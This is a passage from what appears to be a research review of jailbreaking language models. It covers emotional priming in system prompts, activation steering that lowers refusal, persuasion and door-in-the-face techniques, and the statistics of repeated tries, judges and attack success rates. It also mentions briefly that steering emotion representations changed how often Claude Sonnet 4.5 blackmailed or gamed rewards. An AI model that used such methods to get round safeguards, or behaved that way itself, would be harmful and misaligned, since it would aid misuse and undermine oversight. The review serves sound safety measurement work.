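In a priming experiment reported in *FreakOut-LLM*, Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put emotional text in the system prompt instead of the user's message. They took 13 texts from earlier research on anxiety in language models. Five were first-person accounts of frightening events, such as an ambush or a car accident. Six were relaxation exercises, and two were neutral texts about a two-chamber legislature and a vacuum cleaner. Ten models received 520 harmful requests after each text, and once more with no system prompt. A classifier that did not see the emotional text judged whether each reply gave harmful help.

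The rate of harmful replies was 2.61 per cent after the stressful texts and 1.58 per cent after the neutral ones. The paper's abstract correctly reports a 65.2 per cent increase, but the absolute difference is about one percentage point, or ten more harmful replies per thousand requests. The standardised effect size, Cohen's *d*, was 0.28, where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Relaxation made no difference, with a rate of 1.61 per cent. With no system prompt the rate was 1.81 per cent, so stress raised it by only 0.8 percentage points over sending the request alone.

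The table shows the results for each model. The odds ratio is the odds of harmful compliance after a stressful text divided by the odds after a neutral one, so a ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Model | Odds ratio | Increase under stress, in percentage points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 2.3 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.4 | Yes |
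| Command R7B | 1.8 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.6 | 1.0 | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.3 | 0.7 | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.2 | No |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.4 | 0.1 | No |
| Phi-4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | No |

Five of the ten models showed a statistically significant increase. Qwen's rate tripled, from 1.25 to 3.77 per cent, while Llama's rose from a much higher 6.44 per cent. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that the safety training of GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast may partly resist emotional manipulation. That may be true, but GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku complied so rarely in any condition that their results are consistent with anything from a halving of the odds to a sixfold increase.

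Harmful compliance also varied with the text. On the five open models, the rate was 4.2 to 4.5 per cent after the ambush story, depending on its length. It was 2.85 per cent after the long version of a military story, lower than the 3.04 per cent after a long relaxation exercise about an autumn walk. Because there were only five stressful texts and two neutral ones, some of the overall difference could come from features of the texts other than stress. The main significance test also treats all the replies as independent, although they share the same 520 requests and a handful of texts, so it probably overstates how certain the result is.

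Kuznetsov and colleagues also scored the open models on questionnaires for anxiety, depression and stress, using the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers. Texts that led to higher distress scores also tended to lead to more harmful compliance, with correlations of at least 0.70. A frightening story could easily increase both, so the correlations don't show that something like a mood makes the models refuse less. The researchers use words such as "stress" as shorthand and do not attribute experience to the models.

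Both this study and Miao and colleagues' tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and the results are compatible. Priming produced an increase of about two points on these models, and 128 requests would be too few to detect an increase of roughly that size. Where the emotion appears may also matter, since a system prompt sets the situation for the whole conversation. Users of a finished product cannot normally write its system prompt, so the finding is more relevant to developers, such as those building a service for emergencies, than to someone trying to jailbreak a public chatbot.

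### Steering emotion-related activations

The most dramatic figure in this literature comes from an experiment in which no user expressed any emotion. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked inside three open models for two dimensions psychologists use to describe feelings: valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to activated. Fear is unpleasant and activated, while relief is pleasant and calm.

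They used a dataset of 211,225 short texts labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. To find a direction for each emotion at every layer, they subtracted the model's average activation for neutral texts from its average for texts expressing that emotion. Other researchers had found a direction for refusal in much the same way. They also asked the model to rate each emotion word for valence and arousal on a scale from −1 to 1, and fitted two perpendicular directions in the activations that best predicted those ratings. To steer the model, they added a multiple of one direction to its activations at every layer and every token.

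On Llama-3.1-8B, raising arousal to the top of the researchers' range cut refusal of the HarmBench requests from 87 to 5 per cent. Lowering it increased refusal on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 8 to 86 per cent.

At those extremes, however, between 29 and 71 per cent of the output no longer resembled the model's normal writing. The 5 per cent figure also measures refusal rather than harmful compliance, so garbled replies lower it. The model still refused 59.5 per cent of the requests at two thirds of the maximum steering strength, and 82.5 per cent at just under a quarter. The effect was smaller on two Qwen models, whose refusal rates fell only from 89.5 to 67.0 per cent even with about seven times as much steering as Llama needed.

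Sun and colleagues explain the effect by the words Llama uses to refuse. Llama began 83.4 per cent of its refusals with "I", usually as part of "I can't", and often began helpful replies with "Here" or "Yes". The typical refusal words are on the unpleasant, calm side of the model's emotional map, so pushing activations towards high arousal makes them less likely. When the researchers prevented the model from updating the scores of 21 such words as it wrote, refusal fell from 86.5 to 26.0 per cent without any emotional steering. Doing the same to 21 random words changed nothing.

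If this explanation is right, steering arousal, like steering along the refusal direction, may change how a model starts its reply without changing how it assesses the request. Sun and colleagues don't claim that vocabulary is the only mechanism, and they didn't test whether steering also affects how the model plans a reply.

According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts that work across many contexts, with main axes that roughly match valence and arousal. Steering these representations changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved. Miao and colleagues give blackmail and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) as the behaviours affected. This is good evidence that emotion concepts influence what a large commercial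 model does, but we can learn little from it about emotional jailbreaks, because neither behaviour involves a user persuading a model to answer a harmful request.

### Why words need not have the same effect

Sun and colleagues' results suggest that an agitated message does not reduce refusal, even if raising arousal in the activations does. They placed short pieces of bad news, such as a friend's death or a fire at the family home, before the test requests. All of these moved the activations towards the unpleasant and calm ends of the two axes, and the one with the largest shift increased refusal by 30 per cent.

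Directions for individual emotions behaved differently from the arousal axis. Adding a small amount of the direction for anger, fear, joy, excitement, sadness or disgust raised the refusal rate on HarmBench from 86.5 per cent to between 90.5 and 93.5 per cent. Several of these are high-arousal emotions, but each direction also reflects valence and other features of the texts it came from.

Steering changes one component of the model's activations by an amount the researcher chooses, and keeps doing so while the model writes its answer. A sentence in a prompt changes many components at once, as when news of a death introduces a subject, a relationship and an expectation of condolence along with its emotional tone. The user cannot isolate the emotional arousal and increase it until the model stops refusing.

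A feeling the model attributes to the user is also different from one that shapes its own reply. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the current speaker's emotion differently from the other speaker's. The model could therefore clearly represent panic as the user's without entering anything like the state that researchers create by steering. No experiment described here has tested this directly. Researchers could do so by measuring how far real appeals move the activations, then steering by the same amount and comparing the answers.

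### Persuasion techniques

Researchers have studied jailbreaks that appeal to reasons, status and relationships for longer than those that appeal to feelings. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) reworded 50 harmful requests using 40 persuasion techniques from social science and reported success rates of at least 92 per cent on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They tried each technique up to ten times and stopped at the first success, so a request counted as successful if any of up to 400 tries worked. Up to 120 tries produced no successes on Claude 1 or Claude 2.

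Emotional appeals were just a few of the 40 techniques behind this result, which is often cited as evidence that emotional manipulation works. When Zeng and colleagues compared techniques on GPT-3.5, logical argument and endorsement by an authority were among the most effective, and threats generally did worse. Negative emotional appeals worked better on some subjects than others.

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) used a more controlled design. For each of seven principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, it compared a prompt that used the principle with a similar one that didn't. The prompts asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied with 33.3 per cent of the control prompts and 72.0 per cent of the persuasive ones. In the control condition,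 the model again sometimes responded with reassurance, answering a request for an insult by offering to listen to whatever was troubling the user.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues then ran a larger experiment on three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before answering (*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, 2026). Every request was for instructions to make one of six regulated substances. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and prompt version, 126,000 in total. Compliance rose from 35.3 per cent without a persuasion principle to 51.3 per cent with one.

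| Principle | What the persuasive version added | Control | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An eminent person makes the request | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model has already answered a milder request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has put effort into a favour | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | Other people commonly do this | 57% | 76% |
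| Unity | A relative makes the request | 23% | 45% |

All 21 combinations of model and principle showed an increase, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Among the prompts closest to emotional appeals, praise added 7 points, time pressure added 9, and a family tie added 22. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a general ranking, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the principle.

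Commitment had the largest effect, but its persuasive version was a staged attack that needed an earlier message and reply. The average for the other six principles rises from about 34 to 46 per cent, an increase of 12 points, compared with 16 when commitment is included.

Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19 to 57 per cent, a wider gap than any principle produced. In the example the researchers give for commitment, the control prompt is just the question, and the models complied with the controls for that principle 47 per cent of the time. They complied less often with the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity, at 26 to 45 per cent. The extra text around those requests, such as a scene in which a stranger approaches a student, seems to have lowered compliance, and persuasion only partly reversed the drop. The experiment therefore shows that social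 cues change a model's answers, but not that a persuasive prompt generally works better than just asking.

The choice of substances also limits the result. After a pilot test, the researchers kept only substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. A cue that changes a borderline decision may have no effect on a request that a model always refuses.

### Asking for less after a refusal

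Salespeople and fundraisers sometimes make a large request they expect to be refused, then ask for the smaller thing they wanted. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested it on nine commercial models. The technique is a useful test of whether models respond to influence as people do, although it takes two messages and so is not a single-prompt attack.

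Each of the 60 small requests was for one negative opinion about a class of real institutions, such as which one best fitted a particular criticism. The large version was a demand to rank the whole class, declare the ranking objectively correct, and insult anyone who disagreed. Jordan made each small request ten times on its own and ten times after the model had responded to the large version. A reply counted as compliance only if two models from other companies both judged it to be.

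| Model | Asked directly | After the large request | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
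| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance, but the other seven are statistically significant. The technique helped on four Anthropic models but backfired on a fifth and on the largest models tested from OpenAI and Google.

Two further conditions helped to explain the pattern. In one, the model first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic, and compliance with the small request then fell on all nine models. If Jordan had used this condition as the baseline instead of the direct request, the conclusion would have changed for five of them. In the other, the model first refused a large request on an unrelated topic. Every model then complied less than it did after refusing a related request, although the difference was not significant on two of them. Retreating from the original demand therefore seems to raise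 compliance on every model, but on some models having just refused something lowers it by more.

Critical opinions about institutions are very different from instructions for a weapon. Jordan also tried the technique on requests from public test sets that six of the models sometimes refused. It didn't significantly increase any model's compliance, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 percentage points less often than when asked directly. Most of those requests were for something usable, such as code or a procedure. When Jordan rewrote 265 of them to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them every time. Changing what the user asked for had far more effect than changing the order of the requests, but the user no longer got the usable content.

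### Whether models inherit human susceptibility

Meincke and colleagues call the models' responses to persuasion "parahuman". They suggest that models learn from human text in which people defer to experts, return favours and treat relatives more leniently than strangers. Human raters then reward cooperative answers, which may reinforce the same tendencies. The researchers consider this the most plausible explanation, but say they do not know exactly why persuasion works.

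If human text were the main cause, a technique that works on people should push most models in the same direction, because developers train them on broadly similar material. The 21 increases in the 2026 persuasion study fit this prediction, but the door-in-the-face results do not. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates when asked directly, but their compliance moved in opposite directions after a refusal. Zeng and colleagues' results also varied by developer, with high success on GPT-4 and none on Claude. Differences in later training are a likely reason, although the companies do not publish enough detail to confirm it.

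The details do not closely match human behaviour either. In the original 1975 field experiment, the door-in-the-face technique raised compliance from 16.7 to 50.0 per cent, but later reviews found a much smaller average effect. Jordan's study found larger changes than those reviews would predict, both increases and decreases. The technique works better on people when the request is for a good cause, but Jordan found no such pattern in the models. The concession did matter for the models, as it does for people, since a smaller request worked better after the refusal of a larger, related one than after an unrelated refusal.

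Some of the persuasion results may reflect reasonable inference rather than susceptibility to pressure. A question that students commonly ask is more likely to be coursework, and a request from an eminent chemist is more likely to have a legitimate purpose than one from a stranger. A model that uses such evidence would comply more often, though it would still be easy to deceive because it cannot check the claim. Praise is a better test of social pressure because it gives the model almost no information about the user's purpose, and it had one of the smallest effects.

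A narrower claim fits the evidence better. Models probably learn from human writing what kind of reply usually follows a social cue, and later training affects whether that reply includes the help the user wanted. This would also explain why the models in Miao and colleagues' experiment sometimes comforted a distressed user without addressing the practical problem, since people often comfort someone who is upset before helping.

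## What a success rate measures, and why one prompt gives different results

A success rate summarizes a whole test and depends on which requests the researchers used, how they sampled replies, and how the judge scored them. A user who sends one role-play prompt gets one reply to one request, so the rate is a poor guide to what that user will see. That reply depends partly on chance and partly on the request and its exact wording.

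### Random sampling and temperature

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If *z*ⱼ is the score of token *j*, its probability is

P(*j*) = exp(*z*ⱼ / T) / Σ exp(*z*ₘ / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens and T is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Suppose that at T = 1 a reply has a 90 per cent chance of opening with a word that leads to a refusal and a 10 per cent chance of opening with one that leads to an answer. At T = 0.5 the chance of the answer falls to 1.2 per cent, and at T = 2 it rises to 25 per cent. At temperature 0 the software simply takes the top token every time.

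The same model can refuse a prompt on one try and help with it on the next, because a reply that starts by agreeing to help tends to continue that way.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often this happens. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, with no jailbreak framing, to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance, and a request counted as flipping if its replies did not all get the same label.

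| Model | Flipped at temperature 0 | Flipped at temperature 1 | Flipped across all 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Average | 7.8% | 19.4% | 24.9% |

Many of these flips were between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average across all 20 replies fell from 24.9 to 11.4 per cent.

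At temperature 0, Llama gave five identical replies to 73.4 per cent of the requests and Qwen 2.5 to only 17.6 per cent, though in theory both should have done so for every request. The replies probably varied because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, which can change the top token and make the rest of the text diverge. The judge also caused some flips. For nine of the 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies, the judge did not label all five the same way.

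Larsen also estimated how often a single test misrepresents a model's usual behaviour. For Llama 3.1 8B, one reply disagreed with the majority label of all 20 about 7.5 per cent of the time, and it took ten replies to reduce the error to about 2 per cent. With the temperature fixed, the error was 1.3 per cent at temperature 0 and 9.7 per cent at temperature 1. The last two figures are probably too low, because the reply under test was always one of the five that determined the majority.

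Framed requests may well be less stable than the plain ones Larsen used. If a request succeeds with probability *p*, two independent replies to it will differ in outcome with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is about 2 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent, and 50 per cent when *p* is one half. So a framing that turns near-certain refusal into an even chance of success also makes the result much harder to predict. This fits Larsen's data, where the requests that got more compliance within each model also had less consistent labels.

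### One try and many tries

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that request *i* succeeds on a single try, for a given prompt, model and judge. With *n* requests, the one-try success rate is the average of these probabilities:

(1/*n*) Σ *p*ᵢ

The chance that *k* tries at request *i* all fail is (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ, so the rate of success within *k* tries is

(1/*n*) Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ]

This second formula assumes that the tries are independent and that *p*ᵢ stays the same from one try to the next.

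The one-try rate does not determine the rate within *k* tries. Suppose a test finds a one-try rate of 5 per cent. Every request might have a 5 per cent chance of success, or 5 per cent of the requests might always succeed and the rest never. The probabilities could also vary more smoothly, for instance following a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. A Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 1.9 has an average of 0.1 / (0.1 + 1.9) = 0.05. With that distribution, about 69 per cent of requests have less than a 1 per cent chance of success, and about 2 per cent have a better than even chance.

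| Tries per request | Every request has a 5% chance | Beta(0.1, 1.9) | 5% always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 13.7% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 23.5% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 34.5% | 5.0% |

For the Beta case, the chance that 20 tries all fail is (1 − 0.1/2) × (1 − 0.1/3) × … × (1 − 0.1/21), or 0.765. The factors get closer to 1 because a request that has failed several times is probably a hard one. The chance of success is 5 per cent on the first try, but about 0.5 per cent on the twentieth if the first nineteen have failed.

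A one-try success rate of 5 per cent is compatible with anything from 5 to 64 per cent within 20 tries. The figure is 64 per cent if every request has the same 5 per cent chance on each try, so that any refusal is due to chance. If some requests always work and the rest never do, it stays at 5 per cent, and a single refusal is enough to show that a request will never work. The one-try average is the same in both cases, so researchers need several replies to each request to tell them apart.

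Larsen's results are closest to the Beta case, because most requests were very unlikely to succeed and a minority succeeded easily. Of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, 454 produced full compliance at least once in 20 replies and the other 87 per cent never did. Among those 454, the median expected number of tries before the first compliance was two.

The science-fiction template that Nguyen and colleagues tested, a role-play prompt, was similarly uneven across requests. On the Vicuna model, it succeeded on 32 per cent of 50 requests when each got one reply and on 66 per cent when each got five. If every request had the same 32 per cent chance of success per reply, five replies would have raised the rate to about 85 per cent.

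Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, ran three automated attacks on two models, with 100 tries at each of 159 requests. They then used the Beta distribution to predict how many requests would succeed within 1,000 tries. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which put each request's observed success rate straight into the formula above, was off by 12.04 points because it treated a request with no successes in 100 tries as one that can never succeed. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

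The independence assumption often fails outside the laboratory. At temperature 0, repeating a prompt produces nearly the same reply, so extra tries add little. A company may block an account after several suspicious requests. When a user rewrites the prompt after each refusal, *p*ᵢ changes with every revision.

### Comparisons that ignore the number of tries

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published result in which one jailbreak method succeeded on 89 per cent of requests and another on 31 per cent. The first method had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in 392 tries 98 per cent of the time, so the comparison does not show which method is more effective.

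They also tested whether repetition alone could produce successes. They sent each of 160 requests from an earlier benchmark to Llama 2 50 times, unchanged, at an unusually high temperature of 2.0. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original benchmark had scored 88 per cent with about as many tries, although with a different judge. Researchers who try a role-play prompt many times should therefore try the bare request just as many times, so that they don't credit the framing with gains that come from repetition.

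On another 100 requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the one-try rate stayed near 20 per cent at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate of success within 49 tries rose steadily as the temperature increased. Raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed but lifted others from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancel out in the one-try average, but even a small chance adds up over 49 tries.

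The same arithmetic helps explain why a prompt can look reliable online. If 300 people try a prompt that has a 1 per cent chance of success, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Anyone who succeeds is more likely than the others to post a screenshot, but each reader who copies the prompt still has a 1 per cent chance.

### Small changes of wording

Rewording a request can change the result even when sampling adds almost no variation. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of each of 370 harmful requests: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mix of Chinese and English, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They sent each version to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 0.

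Averaged over the models, harmful compliance was between 8 and 13 per cent for every version of the requests. But different requests succeeded in different versions. Depending on the model, between 5.4 and 13.0 per cent of requests got a safe reply in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other version. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied harmfully with 14.9 per cent of requests in the original wording and a smaller share in every other version, yet 27.8 per cent of requests succeeded in at least one version.

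To check that this was not chance, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to two of the models. None of the 370 requests became unsafe on either. Larsen's higher figure, 7.8 per cent at temperature 0, is not directly comparable because Larsen counted any change among three labels, including from refusal to partial help, and tested different models.

The hypothetical question is the version closest to a fictional framing, and on average it did not increase harmful compliance. On DeepSeek-V3 it cut compliance from 18.9 to 6.8 per cent. A few requests that had failed in the original wording still succeeded as hypothetical questions, 1.1 per cent of the total on DeepSeek-V3 and 4.6 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reframing can therefore work for a particular request even if it lowers the success rate overall.

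The versions tended to succeed on the same requests more often than chance would predict. If their successes had been independent, at least one version would have succeeded on 26 to 58 per cent of requests, depending on the model, but Zhou and colleagues observed only 12 to 28 per cent. Some of this overlap may be due to their method, because three of the four rewordings relied on the same Chinese translation software. Wording also affected responses to a separate set of harmless requests, 6 to 18 per cent of which were answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other.

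In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) had one model write prompts for another using role-play, logical appeals or appeals to authority. In the first round against Mistral-7B, role-play succeeded on 19 of 100 requests, logical appeals on 17 and appeals to authority on 24. At least one of the three succeeded on 48. The researchers conclude that different framings succeed on different requests.

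That may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Three independent tries with those success rates would succeed at least once on about 49 per cent of requests, almost exactly what the researchers observed. They did not report the success rate for using the same framing three times, so much of the gain could have come from having three tries. To separate the effect of varying the framing from the effect of extra tries, a study would have to compare three framings used once each with one framing used three times.

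### The requests in the test

Some requests get much less predictable replies than others. In an exploratory analysis, Larsen sorted requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89.3 per cent were unstable, compared with 22 per cent of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. Copyright requests also had a high compliance rate, at 45.9 per cent. Safety training probably gives a model a clearer rule about self-harm than about quoting a protected text.

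A test set with many borderline requests will therefore produce high and unstable success rates, even if the model reliably refuses the most dangerous ones. Some requests in published sets are hardly harmful. The 160-request benchmark that Chouldechova and colleagues examined includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of its ten requests about political activities. The benchmark's reported success rates were 31 to 52 per cent with no jailbreak.

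Repetition within a test set can also distort the success rate. *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions. A role-play prompt that happens to work well on that subject gains almost 5 percentage points from what is essentially one question.

Souly and colleagues built a replacement, StrongREJECT, with 313 distinct requests that current models from the major developers refused. They chose questions with factual answers that a person could find online within an hour, so that the quality of a jailbroken reply could be checked. As a result, the set leaves out the most dangerous requests, whose answers are hard to find.

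### Replies that neither refuse nor help

StrongREJECT was mainly a response to early studies, many of which counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the model did not explicitly refuse. In one of Souly and colleagues' examples, the model cackles, says it no longer cares about rules and promises to help, but then only repeats the user's question in pieces.

Souly and colleagues repeated some published tests and got lower success rates. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 in 43 per cent of cases, and gave as an example the opening of what appeared to be bomb instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent, and the full replies contained nothing anyone could act on. They found the same with several other jailbreaks, and most of the 37 they tested scored well below the rates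 in the original papers.

Their own judge is a language model that decides whether a reply refused and rates how specific and how convincing it was. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply has to contain detailed and believable information to score well, and an empty one scores 0 however willing it sounds.

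To test this judge and several others, they had five people rate each of 1,361 replies from 1 to 5. They rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1 and used each reply's median rating as the correct score. The table shows how far each judge was from the human score on average.

| Judge | Average difference from human score |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 |
| Language model asked whether the reply refused | +0.35 |
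| GPT-4 asked how harmful the reply was | +0.21 |
| Classifier trained for HarmBench | +0.01 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 |

Searching for refusal phrases overestimated success by almost half the scale. It also ranked the jailbreaks badly. On GPT-3.5, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the methods it placed near the top tended to be among the less useful. A researcher who used it to choose between role-play prompts could easily have picked those that most often made the model agree eagerly but give little useful content.

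### Judges still disagree

Later judges look at the content of a reply, but they still often miss harmful replies and flag harmless ones. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with human majority votes on 596 replies. Three general language models used as judges caught between 6 and 65 per cent of the replies that people considered harmful. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4 per cent, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was not harmful according to the human raters.

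*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses 6,442 replies with human-verified labels and reports the opposite bias. Its automated judges overestimated the success of attacks and were on average only slightly better than a coin toss. The two studies used different replies and judges, so both results can be right, and no single correction will fix every published rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

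measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it labels as successes. If a judge has a TPR of 90 per cent and an FPR of 10 per cent, a true success rate of 5 per cent will be measured as 14 per cent, and most of the attempts counted as successes will be failures. These error rates can also vary with the model under test. In one example, two systems each have a true success rate of 50 per cent and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both, but the measured rates are 60 per cent and 46 per cent.

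False positives accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it has a 63 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless replies. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unchanged requests 100 times at temperature 0.8. When any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, every request succeeded at least once. The share of requests that succeeded at least once was 80 per cent with a trained classifier, 50 per cent with a language model using the StrongREJECT criteria, and about 42 per cent in an informal check by one of the researchers. None of these requests had succeeded on a single try under any of the three automated judges. Repetition evidently produces some real harmful compliance, but much of the apparent 100 per cent came from counting incoherent text as a success.

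Role-play is especially hard to grade because the reply may be a story, a speech or a report on an imaginary exercise. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* found that adding harmless framing around a harmful reply, without changing the harmful text, reversed its language-model judges' verdicts in 57 to 100 per cent of cases. A single sentence of refusal before the harmful text was often enough. Some judges could therefore record a refusal when a model says it can't help and then has its character explain everything.

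The opposite mistake is to treat dark or technical-sounding fiction as real help. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* has grading rules for both mistakes. It counts a usable procedure as harmful compliance even if the procedure appears as a third-person account of past events, and it does not count a disclaimer alone as a refusal. But it does not count villainous intentions, attack vocabulary or a promise to give instructions later as harmful compliance unless the response also contains concrete content.

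Judges also disagree about persuasive prompts. Nguyen and colleagues tested requests reworded with five persuasion techniques on three models. The StrongREJECT-style judge counted success on 52.7 per cent of requests and the trained classifier on 6.7 per cent. The researchers had no independent human labels for these replies, so their data cannot show which figure is more accurate. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks over several messages, also reports a gap of about 30 per cent between two judges on two of its models.

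### Whether a jailbroken answer is any good

Even with a perfect judge, a jailbreak can fail because the model answers badly. Souly and colleagues suspected that the prompts most likely to prevent a refusal also made models less capable. To test this without refusals affecting the results, they applied their 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests for Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, and to 171 harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in ordinary models tended to produce worse answers.

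Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. A model that has to decode a cipher or follow pages of strange instructions may have less capacity left for the question. In 2024, this was a reasonable explanation for why so many jailbreaks produced little useful output.

The loss is smaller in more capable models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models at Anthropic. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers and nine used other methods, including role-play. The questions came from five multiple-choice biology tests and were harmless, so a drop in accuracy should mostly reflect lost ability. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best. They defined the relative loss as

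loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it)

Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its accuracy across all jailbreaks and tests, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7 per cent. The table shows average accuracy on two of the tests, one that mostly requires recalling facts (WMDP Bio) and one that requires more reasoning (GPQA Diamond).

| Model | Recall, no jailbreak | Recall, jailbroken | Reasoning, no jailbreak | Reasoning, jailbroken |
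|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% | 55.1% | 64.6% | 39.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 85.5% | 73.8% | 70.2% | 51.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 77.8% | 74.2% | 56.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 82.4% | 83.3% | 68.5% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 89.9% | 87.8% | 92.4% | 87.3% |

On the reasoning test, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher than Opus 4.5 without a jailbreak. A jailbreak can also still matter when the relative loss in score shrinks. On a test about designing DNA-cloning experiments, for example, Opus 4.6 fell from 97.0 to 73.2 per cent when jailbroken.

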